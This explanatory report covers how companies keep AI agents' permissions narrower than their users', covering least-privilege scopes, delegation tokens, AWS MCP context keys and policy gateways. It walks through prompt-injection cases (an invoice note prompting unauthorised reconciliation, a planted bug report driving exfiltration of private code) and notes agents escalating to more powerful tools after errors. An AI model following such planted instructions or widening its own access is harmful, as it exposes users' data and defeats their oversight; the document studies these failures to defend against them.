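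Still, someone who approves nearly every prompt has little reason to read the next one closely. A standing policy reduces the number of prompts by settling some questions in advance. Under Ana's policy, her agent may never reconcile an account, so she never has to decide whether to allow it.

### Predicting users' answers

If people's answers are consistent, software could learn to answer for them. Wu and colleagues tried this with their study data. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, some of a participant's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. They also gave it predictions from a second program, which looked for participants who had made similar choices. The model then predicted whether the participant would always share another piece of data or never share it.

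The model was right 85.1 per cent of the time. A program that always answered yes would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, because participants had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in this test. Without any earlier decisions from the participant, the model was right 66.9 per cent of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier questions raised this to 77.7 per cent.

The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It would have shared 15.2 per cent of the data that participants had said never to share. In finance, its accuracy was 81.5 per cent and it mostly erred towards caution, refusing 28.3 per cent of what participants had allowed. For payment details, it was right only 59.1 per cent of the time. Using only the model's most confident predictions could raise overall accuracy to 94.4 per cent, but these covered about a quarter of the decisions, and the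 user would have to make the rest.

The main objection to the method is that it learns what people choose, including their mistakes, so even a perfectly accurate prediction would allow too much sharing for someone who already shares too much. Learning from similar people is also a problem for a per-user policy. If most accountants let their agents draft entries, the software might predict that Ana wants this too, and erase the difference that her policy was supposed to record. Wu and colleagues present their model as a first exploration and expect users to be able to correct it.

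### Computing the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, rather than asking a model what the agent should be allowed to do. It then asks the user to approve any permissions the agent doesn't already have. The calculation uses scopes, which are bundles of operations that a service such as Gmail lets an outside program request together. For example, if the agent plans to list a user's messages and then open one, MiniScope checks the service's public documentation to find which scopes allow each operation.

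Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a poor result, because one operation often belongs to several scopes. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem:

minimise ∑ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, such that ∑ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes *v* that allow each planned operation

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope requests scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The condition requires every operation in the plan to be allowed by at least one requested scope. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

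Suppose Ben's agent plans to open an invoice and save a draft, and the accounting system offers three scopes.

| Scope | Operations it allows | Can open an invoice | Can save a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reading | 4 | Yes | No |
| Drafting | 5 | No | Yes |
| Data entry | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The narrowest scope for opening an invoice is Invoice reading, and the narrowest for saving a draft is Drafting. Their scores add up to 4 + 5 = 9. Data entry covers both operations with a score of 6, so MiniScope would request only that scope.

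This is the smallest set by number of operations, but not necessarily the safest. If Data entry also includes posting, the agent gains a serious power that it would not have had under the other two scopes. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a measure other than the number of operations, and a company could give posting a weight of 100. Someone then has to choose the weights, which is another policy decision.

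The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a model had written for ten real applications, each with 32 to 247 operations. They also asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, but two open models did so in only 20 to 34 per cent. These models are from 2025, so current ones may do better. MiniScope made tasks take 1 to 6 per cent longer, a much smaller delay than a second model would add.

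Six of the nine connectors examined, which link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting messages, though the connector advertised only reading. A company could run the same check on its own agents without adopting the rest of MiniScope.

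MiniScope still depends on the user to refuse access that the agent shouldn't have. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now requires wider access to Gmail, so the user sees a permission request she didn't expect. The attack fails if she refuses. MiniScope calculates the least access that the agent's plan needs, whether or not the plan is a good one. It also can't stop misuse within a scope that the user has approved, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

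It is uncertain how often users would have to confirm what an agent does. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that 18 to 60 per cent of requests required a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. That was fewer confirmations than when the user had to decide on every operation separately. But a model invented the requests, and the users were either fixed rules or another model, so nobody has measured how real people would respond.

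Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, argues that there may be no single smallest set of permissions sufficient for a task. Xu calls a sufficient set minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. Two minimal sets can each allow something that the other doesn't. For example, a program can read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changing data in BigQuery. The other, Google's read-only scope, allows 565 operations across 27 services. By its usual measure, MiniScope would choose the scope with 286 operations. A company worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, while one worried about leaks might prefer the scope that covers fewer services.

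To see how common this is, Xu examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and generated tasks by grouping related operations. Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, had no unique smallest set of permissions. For Google the figure was 3.2 per cent. Because the tasks were constructed, agents may meet such cases more or less often in real work.

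Official risk ratings are not always enough to choose between permissions. In one Microsoft task, an application could use a permission that reaches 355 operations or another that reaches 11, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege level. When Xu listed the options, six language models chose a minimal set in 99.0 per cent of decisions. In 22.1 per cent, however, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. This would suit an administrator setting a policy for a year better than a user who has already answered twenty prompts that day.

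### Temporary increases under elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa) proposes lending an agent extra permissions for short periods when its work is as varied as a programmer's. The agent always has a small set of baseline permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most it may borrow. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which is a list of operations and combinations of operations that are forbidden however much the agent may borrow.

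Everything the agent borrows costs units from a budget that refills over time. The cost for each minute is

ρ = *s* · ∑ *h* · *w*

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* is 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, the agent may never combine untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send things outside. With one of the three, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third.

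The paper works through an agent that has to repair a program in a public code repository. It has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted text, so *s* is 1.5. It spends six minutes reading the code to find the fault, at a cost of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. It then asks for permission to write. Since others can see what it writes, *s* rises to 3, and because this is its second request in a short time, *h* for writing is about 1.22. The cost becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. After six more minutes the agent has finished and returns both permissions:

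6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

If the agent had asked for both read and write permission at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units and been able to write for more than three times as long. The plan that uses fewer units is also safer, because the agent can write for less time. If the agent doesn't return a permission, the system revokes read permission after an hour and write permission after 20 minutes.

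In a second case, a planted bug report contains instructions for the agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository after another, and its budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, its budget won't cover a ninth. When the budget runs out, the system takes back all eight. By then the agent has had access to each for between 11 and 18 minutes, which is ample time to copy them into its working text. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking publication because the agent has seen both untrusted text and private data. The block remains after the system takes the repositories back, since the agent may still have their contents.

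The budget therefore limits exposure but can't be the only protection. It does help the owner, who receives one request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. The owner would probably find that request odd during a routine summary of bug reports.

Over time, the system looks for patterns in which permissions an agent borrows. If Ben's agent borrowed permission to draft in most of its recent tasks, the system would suggest adding it to the baseline. It would also suggest removing any permission the agent had stopped using. Ben's manager would decide. This could reduce the work of reviewing 60 policies, but the paper warns that a series of reasonable additions can gradually leave an agent with too many permissions.

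Nobody has yet tested the proposal. The weights and budget in the example are illustrative, and its figures come from a short simulation, not from a working agent. Nobody knows whether a model that sees the weights would choose the plan that uses less of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues ran an experiment that labelled tools with their privilege levels, and it gives some reason to think a model would, though the experiment set no budget.

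## Telling the agent's requests from the user's own

An agent policy applies only to the agent's requests, so a system has to distinguish them from the user's own. The accounting system should check only Ana's permissions when she reconciles an account herself, but it should also check the agent policy and the ceiling when her agent tries to reconcile one.

If the system mistakes Ana's request for her agent's, she can't do her job, and she will probably complain the same day. If it mistakes the agent's request for hers, the agent can reconcile, and no error message alerts anyone.

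The second mistake is easy to make in a system that looks for a mark on agents' requests and assumes that everything else comes from a person. If an agent's requests lose the mark, the agent gets all its user's rights, which is the reverse of default deny. For the most serious operations, a company can require proof that a person is present. In Biometric Update, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check, because an approval proves nothing if the agent can click the button itself. If reconciling required such a check, an unmarked request from Ana's agent would fail.

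### Impersonation and delegation in the accounting log

Under impersonation, the agent uses Ana's password, session or token and appears to the accounting system as Ana. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and presents it together with hers. If the agent opens invoice INV-2207, the log lists only Ana under impersonation but can list both Ana and the agent under delegation.

| What happened | User in the log | Agent in the log | Operation |
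|---|---|---|---|
| Ana opened the invoice | ana | none | read INV-2207 |
| Her agent opened it by impersonating her | ana | none | read INV-2207 |
| Her agent opened it under delegation | ana | invoice-agent | read INV-2207 |

The first two entries are identical, so neither an auditor nor the policy layer could tell them apart. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the same problem in government systems, where a log may show an employee's account but not whether the employee or an agent acted.

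Agents often impersonate their users because it is convenient. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes people giving agents their personal and work passwords, and companies running agents on employees' computers under the employees' own accounts. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't credibly deny what they did. If Ana's agent wrongly reconciled an account in her name, she could not prove that it wasn't her, and she could also blame the agent for a mistake she made herself.

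An agent doing work that belongs to the company, such as the nightly import of invoices, needs only its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, says the same of an agent that sorts every customer's support tickets. He thinks an agent that works for one person, as Ana's does, should present both its own identity and that person's. He would not let either kind of agent borrow a person's login.

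### A delegated request, step by step

OAuth is a family of standards that let one program use another on a person's behalf without knowing her password. The program presents a token, which is usually a short, digitally signed record of who may do what. OAuth Token Exchange, which the Internet's standards body published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another, and the new token can name both a user and an agent. Suppose Ana asks her agent to open INV-2207:

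1. Ana signs in through the company's identity server, which issues a token that names her.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the server with a credential that belongs to it.
3. The agent's software sends the server both proofs and requests a token for the accounting system.
4. The server verifies them, checks that this agent may work for Ana, and issues a short-lived token that names both.
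5. The agent's software sends the new token with the tool call.
6. The accounting system verifies the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient. It reads both names, applies Ana's permissions, her agent policy and the ceiling, and records both names in the log.

Without the signature and expiry time, the token from step 4 could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "accounting",
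  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the server certifies. The "sub" claim names the subject, Ana, whose authority the agent is using. The "aud" claim names the audience, the only system that should accept the token. The "act" claim names the actor, which here is the agent.

The "act" claim separates delegation from impersonation. RFC 8693 supports both, and if a server leaves the claim out, its token makes the agent look like Ana. So a supplier's statement that its product supports token exchange doesn't show which one it does. The receiving system also has to read the claim. Older accounting software that reads only "sub" would treat even a token that includes "act" as Ana's own, and the agent could then reconcile unless the policy layer had already stopped the request.

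The exchange also has to keep Ana's original token away from the accounting system. If that system accepted it, an agent could skip steps 3 and 4 and present itself as Ana. Giving the original token a different audience prevents this, as long as the accounting system checks the audience. Keeping both tokens out of the model's reach is safer still. Thakker recommends using a proxy, a program that attaches the credential to each outgoing call. He warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is a confused deputy, and that sharing one credential among all agents makes them look the same in the logs.

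Many tokens can be used by anyone who holds them. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, and methods that also require the sender to prove that it holds a secret key. Thakker would tie a token to the machine that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. He also warns about refresh tokens, which programs use to get new tokens when old ones expire. An agent with a ten-minute token and a refresh token stored beside it effectively has a long-lived credential.

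### Naming one action on one resource

An ordinary OAuth token limits a program by means of scopes such as `invoices.read`, which often cover a whole class of records. Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023 as RFC 9396, let the program describe what it wants in more detail. At step 3, the request for Ana's agent could include this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "accounting_record",
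  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "INV-2207"
}]
```

If the server approves the request, it issues a token that lets the agent read one invoice. If the invoice contains an injected instruction to settle all open items, the agent can't use this token to follow it. But the agent might request another token for reconciling, so the server has to apply the agent policy to each request. The standard defines the description's structure, but the company or its software supplier must define what "accounting_record" means and which actions it allows.

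The two standards pass a decision from one system to another but don't make it. As Vuppala points out, the organisation has to determine what a user may delegate, and the receiving system has to enforce it. A rule that Ben's agent may draft entries in the accounting system but Ana's may not therefore has to come from the organisation. A valid token also doesn't show that Ana wanted the action, because an agent that misunderstood her can obtain a token for the wrong invoice as easily as for the right one.

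Tokens can also go out of date. Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. If the finance director reopens August for corrections, a token that lets Ana's agent read an August invoice will still look valid. The accounting system should therefore use the token only to establish who is asking, and should check the current status of the period itself.

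### AWS's marks for requests from agents

AWS recognises an agent's requests by whether they come through one of its MCP servers. It runs several of these servers for its customers, to let agents use its cloud services. According to AWS's troubleshooting guide, the main server uses the person's credentials and needs the same permissions as a direct request. Without a further rule, an agent connected this way could delete any file its user could delete.

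AWS's managed MCP servers add two context keys, which are facts about a request that access rules can check. The key `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for a request that comes through any of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` holds the server's name. AWS says in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* that it adds the keys inside its own service, so callers can't forge them.

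One of its examples stops agents from deleting files in S3. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
refuse  deleting a file or a whole storage area
  if    aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true
```

Suppose a developer has permission to delete files under another policy. When she deletes a file herself, the request has no `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` key, so the deny rule's condition is false and her permission allows the deletion. When her agent makes the same request through a managed server, the server adds the key with the value "true". The deny rule then applies and blocks the deletion, because deny rules take priority over permissions.

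The context keys replaced special MCP permissions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, which customers could previously allow or deny in their rules. Rules that use the old permissions no longer have any effect. This matters mainly for deny rules, which may have been the only thing keeping agents out, so some companies may have lost protection without noticing. AWS tells customers to rewrite such rules with the new keys.

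### A missing key and StringNotEquals

Another AWS example shows how easily a rule for agents can catch people too. It concerns EKS, a service for running applications, and is supposed to allow EKS operations through the dedicated EKS MCP server but not through the general AWS one. In AWS's *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, the refusal has a single condition:

```
refuse  every EKS operation
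  if    aws:CalledViaAWSMCP is not equal to "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
```

A request that a person makes directly has no such key. IAM, AWS's access control system, treats a "not equal" comparison (`StringNotEquals`) as true when the key is missing, so the condition is met and the rule denies the request. An engineer with full EKS permissions could then use EKS only through an agent.

The other AWS post gives the same example but adds the condition that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` must be true. AWS applies a refusal only if all its conditions hold, and the added condition is false when its key is missing. The table compares the two versions.

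| Request for an EKS operation | "Not equal" alone | "Not equal", and the request came through a managed server |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, through the EKS server | Not refused | Not refused |
| Agent, through the general AWS server | Refused | Refused |
| Person, directly | Refused | Not refused |
| Agent, directly | Refused | Not refused |

AWS introduces the shorter version as allowing EKS operations "only when called through the EKS MCP server", which, taken literally, includes refusing direct requests. But the post as a whole is about treating agents differently from people, and a company that copied the rule for that purpose would find that it also refuses its employees' own direct requests. The company should test any such rule with a request from a person as well as one from an agent. Even if a rule doesn't refuse the engineer's direct requests, she still needs a separate policy that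 grants her EKS access, because the allow rule in this example covers only requests through the EKS server.

### Requests without a mark

AWS acknowledges the limit shown in the last row of the table. The keys mark only requests that come through its managed MCP servers. If an agent sends a request to AWS another way, for example by running a command on its user's computer, the request has no mark and looks like the user's own. AWS suggests removing general-purpose tools from agents that don't need them, and giving the underlying account only permissions that would be safe for the agent to use. Restricting the account works however the agent sends its requests, but it also restricts the user if they share the account. Giving the agent a separate account with fewer permissions avoids this.

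MCP servers that a company runs itself don't add the keys. The company can program them to attach a label such as "AccessType: AI" when they open a session, and write rules based on that label. The server's code sets the label, so anyone who can change that code can remove the label.

The keys also identify the agent less precisely than an "act" claim does. AWS's sample log entry lists a developer's role as the user and shows that the request came through `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, but it doesn't name the agent. If Ana ran two agents through the same server, rules based on these keys would apply equally to both. The company can still set separate limits for Ana's and Ben's agents by attaching a different rule to each account, because the credentials identify the person. AWS's log also omits these requests unless the customer turns on recording of "data events".

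### Handing work from one agent to another

Ana's agent may pass part of a job to a second agent, for instance one that specialises in reading scanned invoices. If the second agent has broader permissions, the first could use it to get around its own policy. Each handover should therefore pass on some or all of the rights the previous agent had, and never more. For a user *u* whose request passes through *n* agents with policies *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the last agent's permissions are

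*E*ₙ(*u*) = *U*(*u*) ∩ *P*₁(*u*) ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ(*u*) ∩ *C*

ServiceNow's successive role masks follow the same pattern within one product. Between separate systems, the list of agents has to travel with the request.

Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration that does this with nested "act" claims. One user, Bob, has access to Finance and Admin documents, and an agent called summarizer-tech has access to Finance and Engineering documents. When the agent works for Bob, it can open only Finance documents and public ones. Bob can open three of the five sample documents himself, and the agent can open two of them for him.

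Suppose summarizer-tech now asks another of Red Hat's agents, reviewer-ops, for a second opinion. That agent covers Engineering and Admin.

| Whose access the system compares | Departments in common |
|---|---|
| Bob and summarizer-tech | Finance |
| Bob and reviewer-ops | Admin |
| Bob, summarizer-tech and reviewer-ops | None |

Red Hat's policy engine, which decides on each request, compares the permissions of every party in the chain, so reviewer-ops can read only public documents. If it compared only Bob and the last agent, the handover would give access to Admin documents that summarizer-tech could not read. Checking every party also makes the second opinion useless in this case, because reviewer-ops can't read the financial report it was supposed to review.

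RFC 8693 handles chains differently. It lets a server nest one "act" claim inside another, with the current agent in the outer one and earlier agents further in:

```json
{
  "sub": "bob",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reviewer-ops",
    "act": { "sub": "summarizer-tech" }
  }
}
```

Under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information only, and a receiving system must not base its access decision on them. A system that followed this rule and looked up permissions by name would compare Bob's permissions with those of reviewer-ops and open the Admin documents. The chain stays safe only if the identity server narrows the rights written into the token at every exchange. A company that combines products from several suppliers needs to know which supplier's product does the narrowing, since each supplier may assume that another's does.

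Red Hat's sample tokens also reverse the standard order of the names, putting the current agent in the main "sub" claim and the person in the innermost "act". Software written for the standard order would treat the agent as the user and look up the wrong permissions. This may not matter in a demonstration where Red Hat controls both the system that issues the token and the one that reads it, but it could when another company's system reads the token.

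The demonstration sets limits for each agent, so everyone who uses summarizer-tech faces the same ones. A per-user policy would have to be added to the comparison as another term. Red Hat also refuses any request that has no user behind it. This prevents an agent from acting on its own, but would block the nightly import of invoices and the ticket-sorting agent that Thakker describes.

### Delegation as a graph

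Ibrahim and Li of Huawei propose recording delegations in a central database instead of fixing them in tokens. They distinguish six types of delegation, which a company could apply to Ana's agent as follows.

| Type of delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do anything Ana may do |
| Scoped | It may only read invoices from closed periods |
| Conditional | It may work only inside the company's network |
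| Depth-bounded | It may hand work to one more agent, which may not hand it on |
| Temporal | It may work for Ana until five o'clock |
| Group | It may work only if both Ana and the finance director agree |

Ibrahim and Li equate full delegation with classical impersonation. Most of the other types of delegation can be combined. For example, an agent could have scoped access that expires at five o'clock and that it may not pass on.

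Their system represents people, agents and folders as points in a graph, and relationships such as "Bob delegates to agent 1" as links between them. For a permission *r*, such as viewing a folder, it admits

people(*r*) ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by people(*r*))

where people(*r*) are the people whom the company's existing rules already admit. An agent gets in if it meets two tests. It must have an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to, and a chain of delegations must lead to it from someone who may view the folder. The existing rules for people stay as they were.

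In the paper's example, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour, and the agent's session is scoped to the engineering department, so it can open an engineering folder that Bob may view. When the hour ends, the delegation expires and the agent loses access, as does any agent it passed the work to, unless that agent is still authorized through another chain of delegation. Nobody has to find and cancel tokens to end this access.

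Repeated delegation is a longer path through the graph, and a depth limit *K* restricts its length. With *K* = 0 the agent can't delegate, and with *K* = 1 it can do so once. This limits how far authority spreads but not how much of it each agent gets. Ibrahim and Li want every handover to narrow the scope, but they leave each company to define what counts as narrower. Their basic rules check that the second agent is in the folder's scope and that a chain connects it to an authorised person, but not that the first agent could have opened the folder. A company would have to add that condition to prevent the kind of leak in the Red Hat example.

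An agent shared between users could use one person's permissions while working for another, because the basic rules link a session to an agent but not to the person it is serving. Suppose Ana and a sales clerk both delegate to the same agent, and the agent has a session in the accounting scope. Ana may view the ledger, so the delegation chain from her could let the agent open it while working for the clerk. Tying each session to one user or giving each person a separate agent would prevent this.

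### The state of the standards

MCP doesn't yet give the accounting system a dependable way to tell Ana's agent from Ana. Servers that use its optional authorisation scheme build on OAuth 2.1, which Ibrahim and Li say treats delegation and scopes the same way as OAuth 2.0. An OAuth token may identify the application Ana uses, but both she and the model can act through that application. A company that wants the token to name both Ana and the agent has to add token exchange itself.

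MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST points out that somebody could use it to collect passwords, and an agent that obtained one could impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but a malicious server could ignore it.

NIST's project on agent identity is at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments in February 2026 through a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the centre received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such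 a project. More respondents favoured extending existing standards than replacing them.

In late October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

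The project is due to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.)

Consumer services are less able than employers to tell an agent's requests from the user's, because they don't control their customers' agents. An employer can issue an identity to every agent it runs, but if a bank's customer gives an agent her password, the agent's requests may look the same as hers to the bank. NIST says that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials, bound to a user's identity, but this work is still in its early phases.

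## Where requests are checked, and what tests have found

Once a system can recognise a request from Ana's agent, something has to refuse the requests her policy forbids. Suppose Ana asks for the total of a supplier's March invoices. One invoice contains a note telling the reader to reconcile the March bank account, and the agent tries to do so. The company could block this attempt in five places.

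| Where | Information the check uses | What it can miss | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Ana's question, the invoice and the note | The model may follow the note anyway | The model |
| The list of tools | Each tool's name and description | What a general tool such as `run_query` can do | Whoever chose the tools, and the server to reject calls to any others |
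| A gateway that inspects calls | The tool, its inputs, the user and the agent | Requests that take another route, and what a tool does once it starts | The gateway's rules, and its record of which permission each call needs |
| The agent's credential | The operations and records it covers | Changes since the server issued it, and other credentials the agent can reach | The identity server, and the accounting system to check the credential |
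| The accounting system | The account's current state and every request to change it | That an agent sent the request, unless the credential names the agent | The accounting software and its administrators |

### Why an instruction to the model is not enforcement

The company could put "never reconcile accounts" in the instructions the model receives before each task. This helps because a model that knows the limit will usually tell Ana about it instead of making a call that fails. But the note in the invoice also reaches the model as text, and the model may follow it.

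*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's text, so the database could no longer treat the text as a command. That solution depends on SQL's strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

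*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model refusing 99 per cent of forbidden requests still leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit. Attackers can also try repeatedly, as a supplier could by planting instructions in weekly invoices. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on programming tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

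### What each of the other checks adds

Leaving the reconciling tool off the agent's list removes the easiest way to follow the note. But software that knows the tool's name may still be able to call it, so the server must also reject the call. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the manual for a commercial gateway, treats listing and calling as separate permissions. By default, every agent can list the tools on any server, but calling one requires a grant to the person the agent works for, or to the agent itself if it works for nobody.

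A gateway can check which invoice a call would open, but it has less information about what happens after the call. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a check on tool calls with a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files and network connections a program can use. When an agent asks to write to a file, the check has only the file name in the request, while the sandbox controls access to the file that the name actually leads to. When the agent runs a command, the check has the command's text, and the sandbox limits what the command can reach. The check has more information about outgoing messages, because it can read their contents as well as the destination, which is all the sandbox has.

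A narrow credential, such as a token that can read only one invoice, still limits the agent if the gateway wrongly allows a request. For high-risk work, Oracle suggests narrow, short-lived credentials instead of standing write permission.

Every request to change the ledger eventually reaches the accounting system or its database. Oracle therefore advises companies to put detailed access rules in the database, where they apply to every SQL command. The agent's attempt to reconcile through `run_query` would then fail no matter how it phrased the command.

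The accounting system's ordinary check wouldn't stop the agent, though, because Ana is allowed to reconcile. Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls* describes how this kind of check keeps an agent within its user's rights in the company's business software. To give the agent fewer rights than its user, the system also has to apply the agent policy.

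### Covering every route to the ledger

Ana's agent might be able to reconcile the March accounts with the reconciling tool, a database command, the accounting system's web page or a file import. It might also ask another agent to do it. A gateway that checks only the reconciling tool doesn't check requests made the other ways. Security engineers call the requirement to check every access "complete mediation".

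Phones can make such checks in the operating system, because apps have to go through it to reach protected services. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents often lack a layer like this. An agent using a browser clicks and types, and a rule about clicks is a poor way to protect a bank account. A research system called ceLLMate instead checks the web requests that the browser sends, which describe the operation more clearly. According to Zhou and Zhang, another system, AgentBound, confines the MCP servers, so it can restrict what a tool does after the agent calls it.

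A new route for sending requests can also undo an existing restriction. Singh and Srinivasa gave an agent small programming tasks in a sandbox without network access. They detected no harm from any attack, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger trial, because the others required an upload. They then let a program outside the sandbox send requests that the tool-call check had approved. Uploads worked again, but attackers could get a secret out by adding it to a message for an approved service, because the check covered only the message's destination. The study used one model and tasks the researchers wrote, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the same gap could occur with any model.

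The agent must also be unable to change the check. Redpanda's gateway has a built-in rule that forbids agents from creating credentials or disabling the switches that shut them down. Administrators can't edit this rule, and no other rule overrides it.

### When the check itself fails

A policy layer can crash, lose its connection or hit an error in one of its own rules. If it "fails open", it lets requests through when this happens, and if it "fails closed", it refuses them. Failing closed is better for reconciling because Ana can still reconcile the account herself, so a refusal mainly inconveniences her. Failing open would give the agent a permission it isn't supposed to have, and an attacker might cause the failure deliberately.

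Redpanda's gateway fails closed. If a rule that forbids something produces an error, the gateway refuses the request instead of skipping the rule. A faulty rule could therefore block a lot of legitimate work. In Redpanda's example, a rule meant to restrict access to agents tagged "confidential" reads the tag without first checking that there is one. This causes an error for every untagged agent, so the gateway would block access to all of them. To prevent this, the software rejects such a rule when an administrator tries to save it.

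Redpanda also warns that a policy change may not take effect as soon as the administrator saves it, which is another reason to test changes before relying on them.

A refusal message should state that the operation is forbidden. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, temporary errors led some agents to switch to more powerful tools, and a refusal that looks like a lost connection could have the same effect.

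### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that can search and summarise a user's email. A company can label messages as confidential and set a data loss prevention rule to keep Copilot from using them. In early 2026, this restriction failed. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's acknowledgement that Copilot was summarising labelled emails despite such rules.

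A Microsoft Office bug exposed confidential emails in users' Sent and Draft folders to Copilot but did not affect the inbox, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Customers began reporting the bug on 21 January, and Microsoft started releasing a fix in early February.

Users could already open the messages in their own Sent and Draft folders. The extra limit that gave the assistant less access than its user failed. Since the companies had set the rule correctly, checking their settings would not have revealed the problem, but a test could have. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes such a test, run after the fix. The writer asked Copilot about a fictitious project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found the email but could not disclose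 the contents. A company could repeat this test after each update, with a planted message in every folder.

### Oracle's policy layer

Oracle has built a prototype for its cloud that gives agents less access than their users have. It uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that evaluates written rules and returns a decision. The cloud's own permission system, OCI IAM, determines who the user is and what she may do. The prototype then applies a narrower limit to the agent.

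In Oracle's example, a user asks for this month's sales report. The prototype stores the request with her verified identity and a time limit, and locks this record so that the agent can't change it. Each time the agent attempts an action, the prototype checks that the action fits the request. OPA then checks whether company policy allows this agent to do it for this user. An action that passes both checks goes to the cloud service, which applies the user's ordinary permissions. These allow her to both read and delete files.

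| What the agent attempts | Does it fit the request? | Does company policy allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales report | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete the sales report | No | Not needed | Blocked |
| Read another team's private report | Possibly | No | Blocked |

In a similar system for Ana's company, the first check would block the agent's attempt to reconcile the account, because Ana asked only for a total. If she had asked the agent to reconcile it, the action would fit her request and only company policy would stop it.

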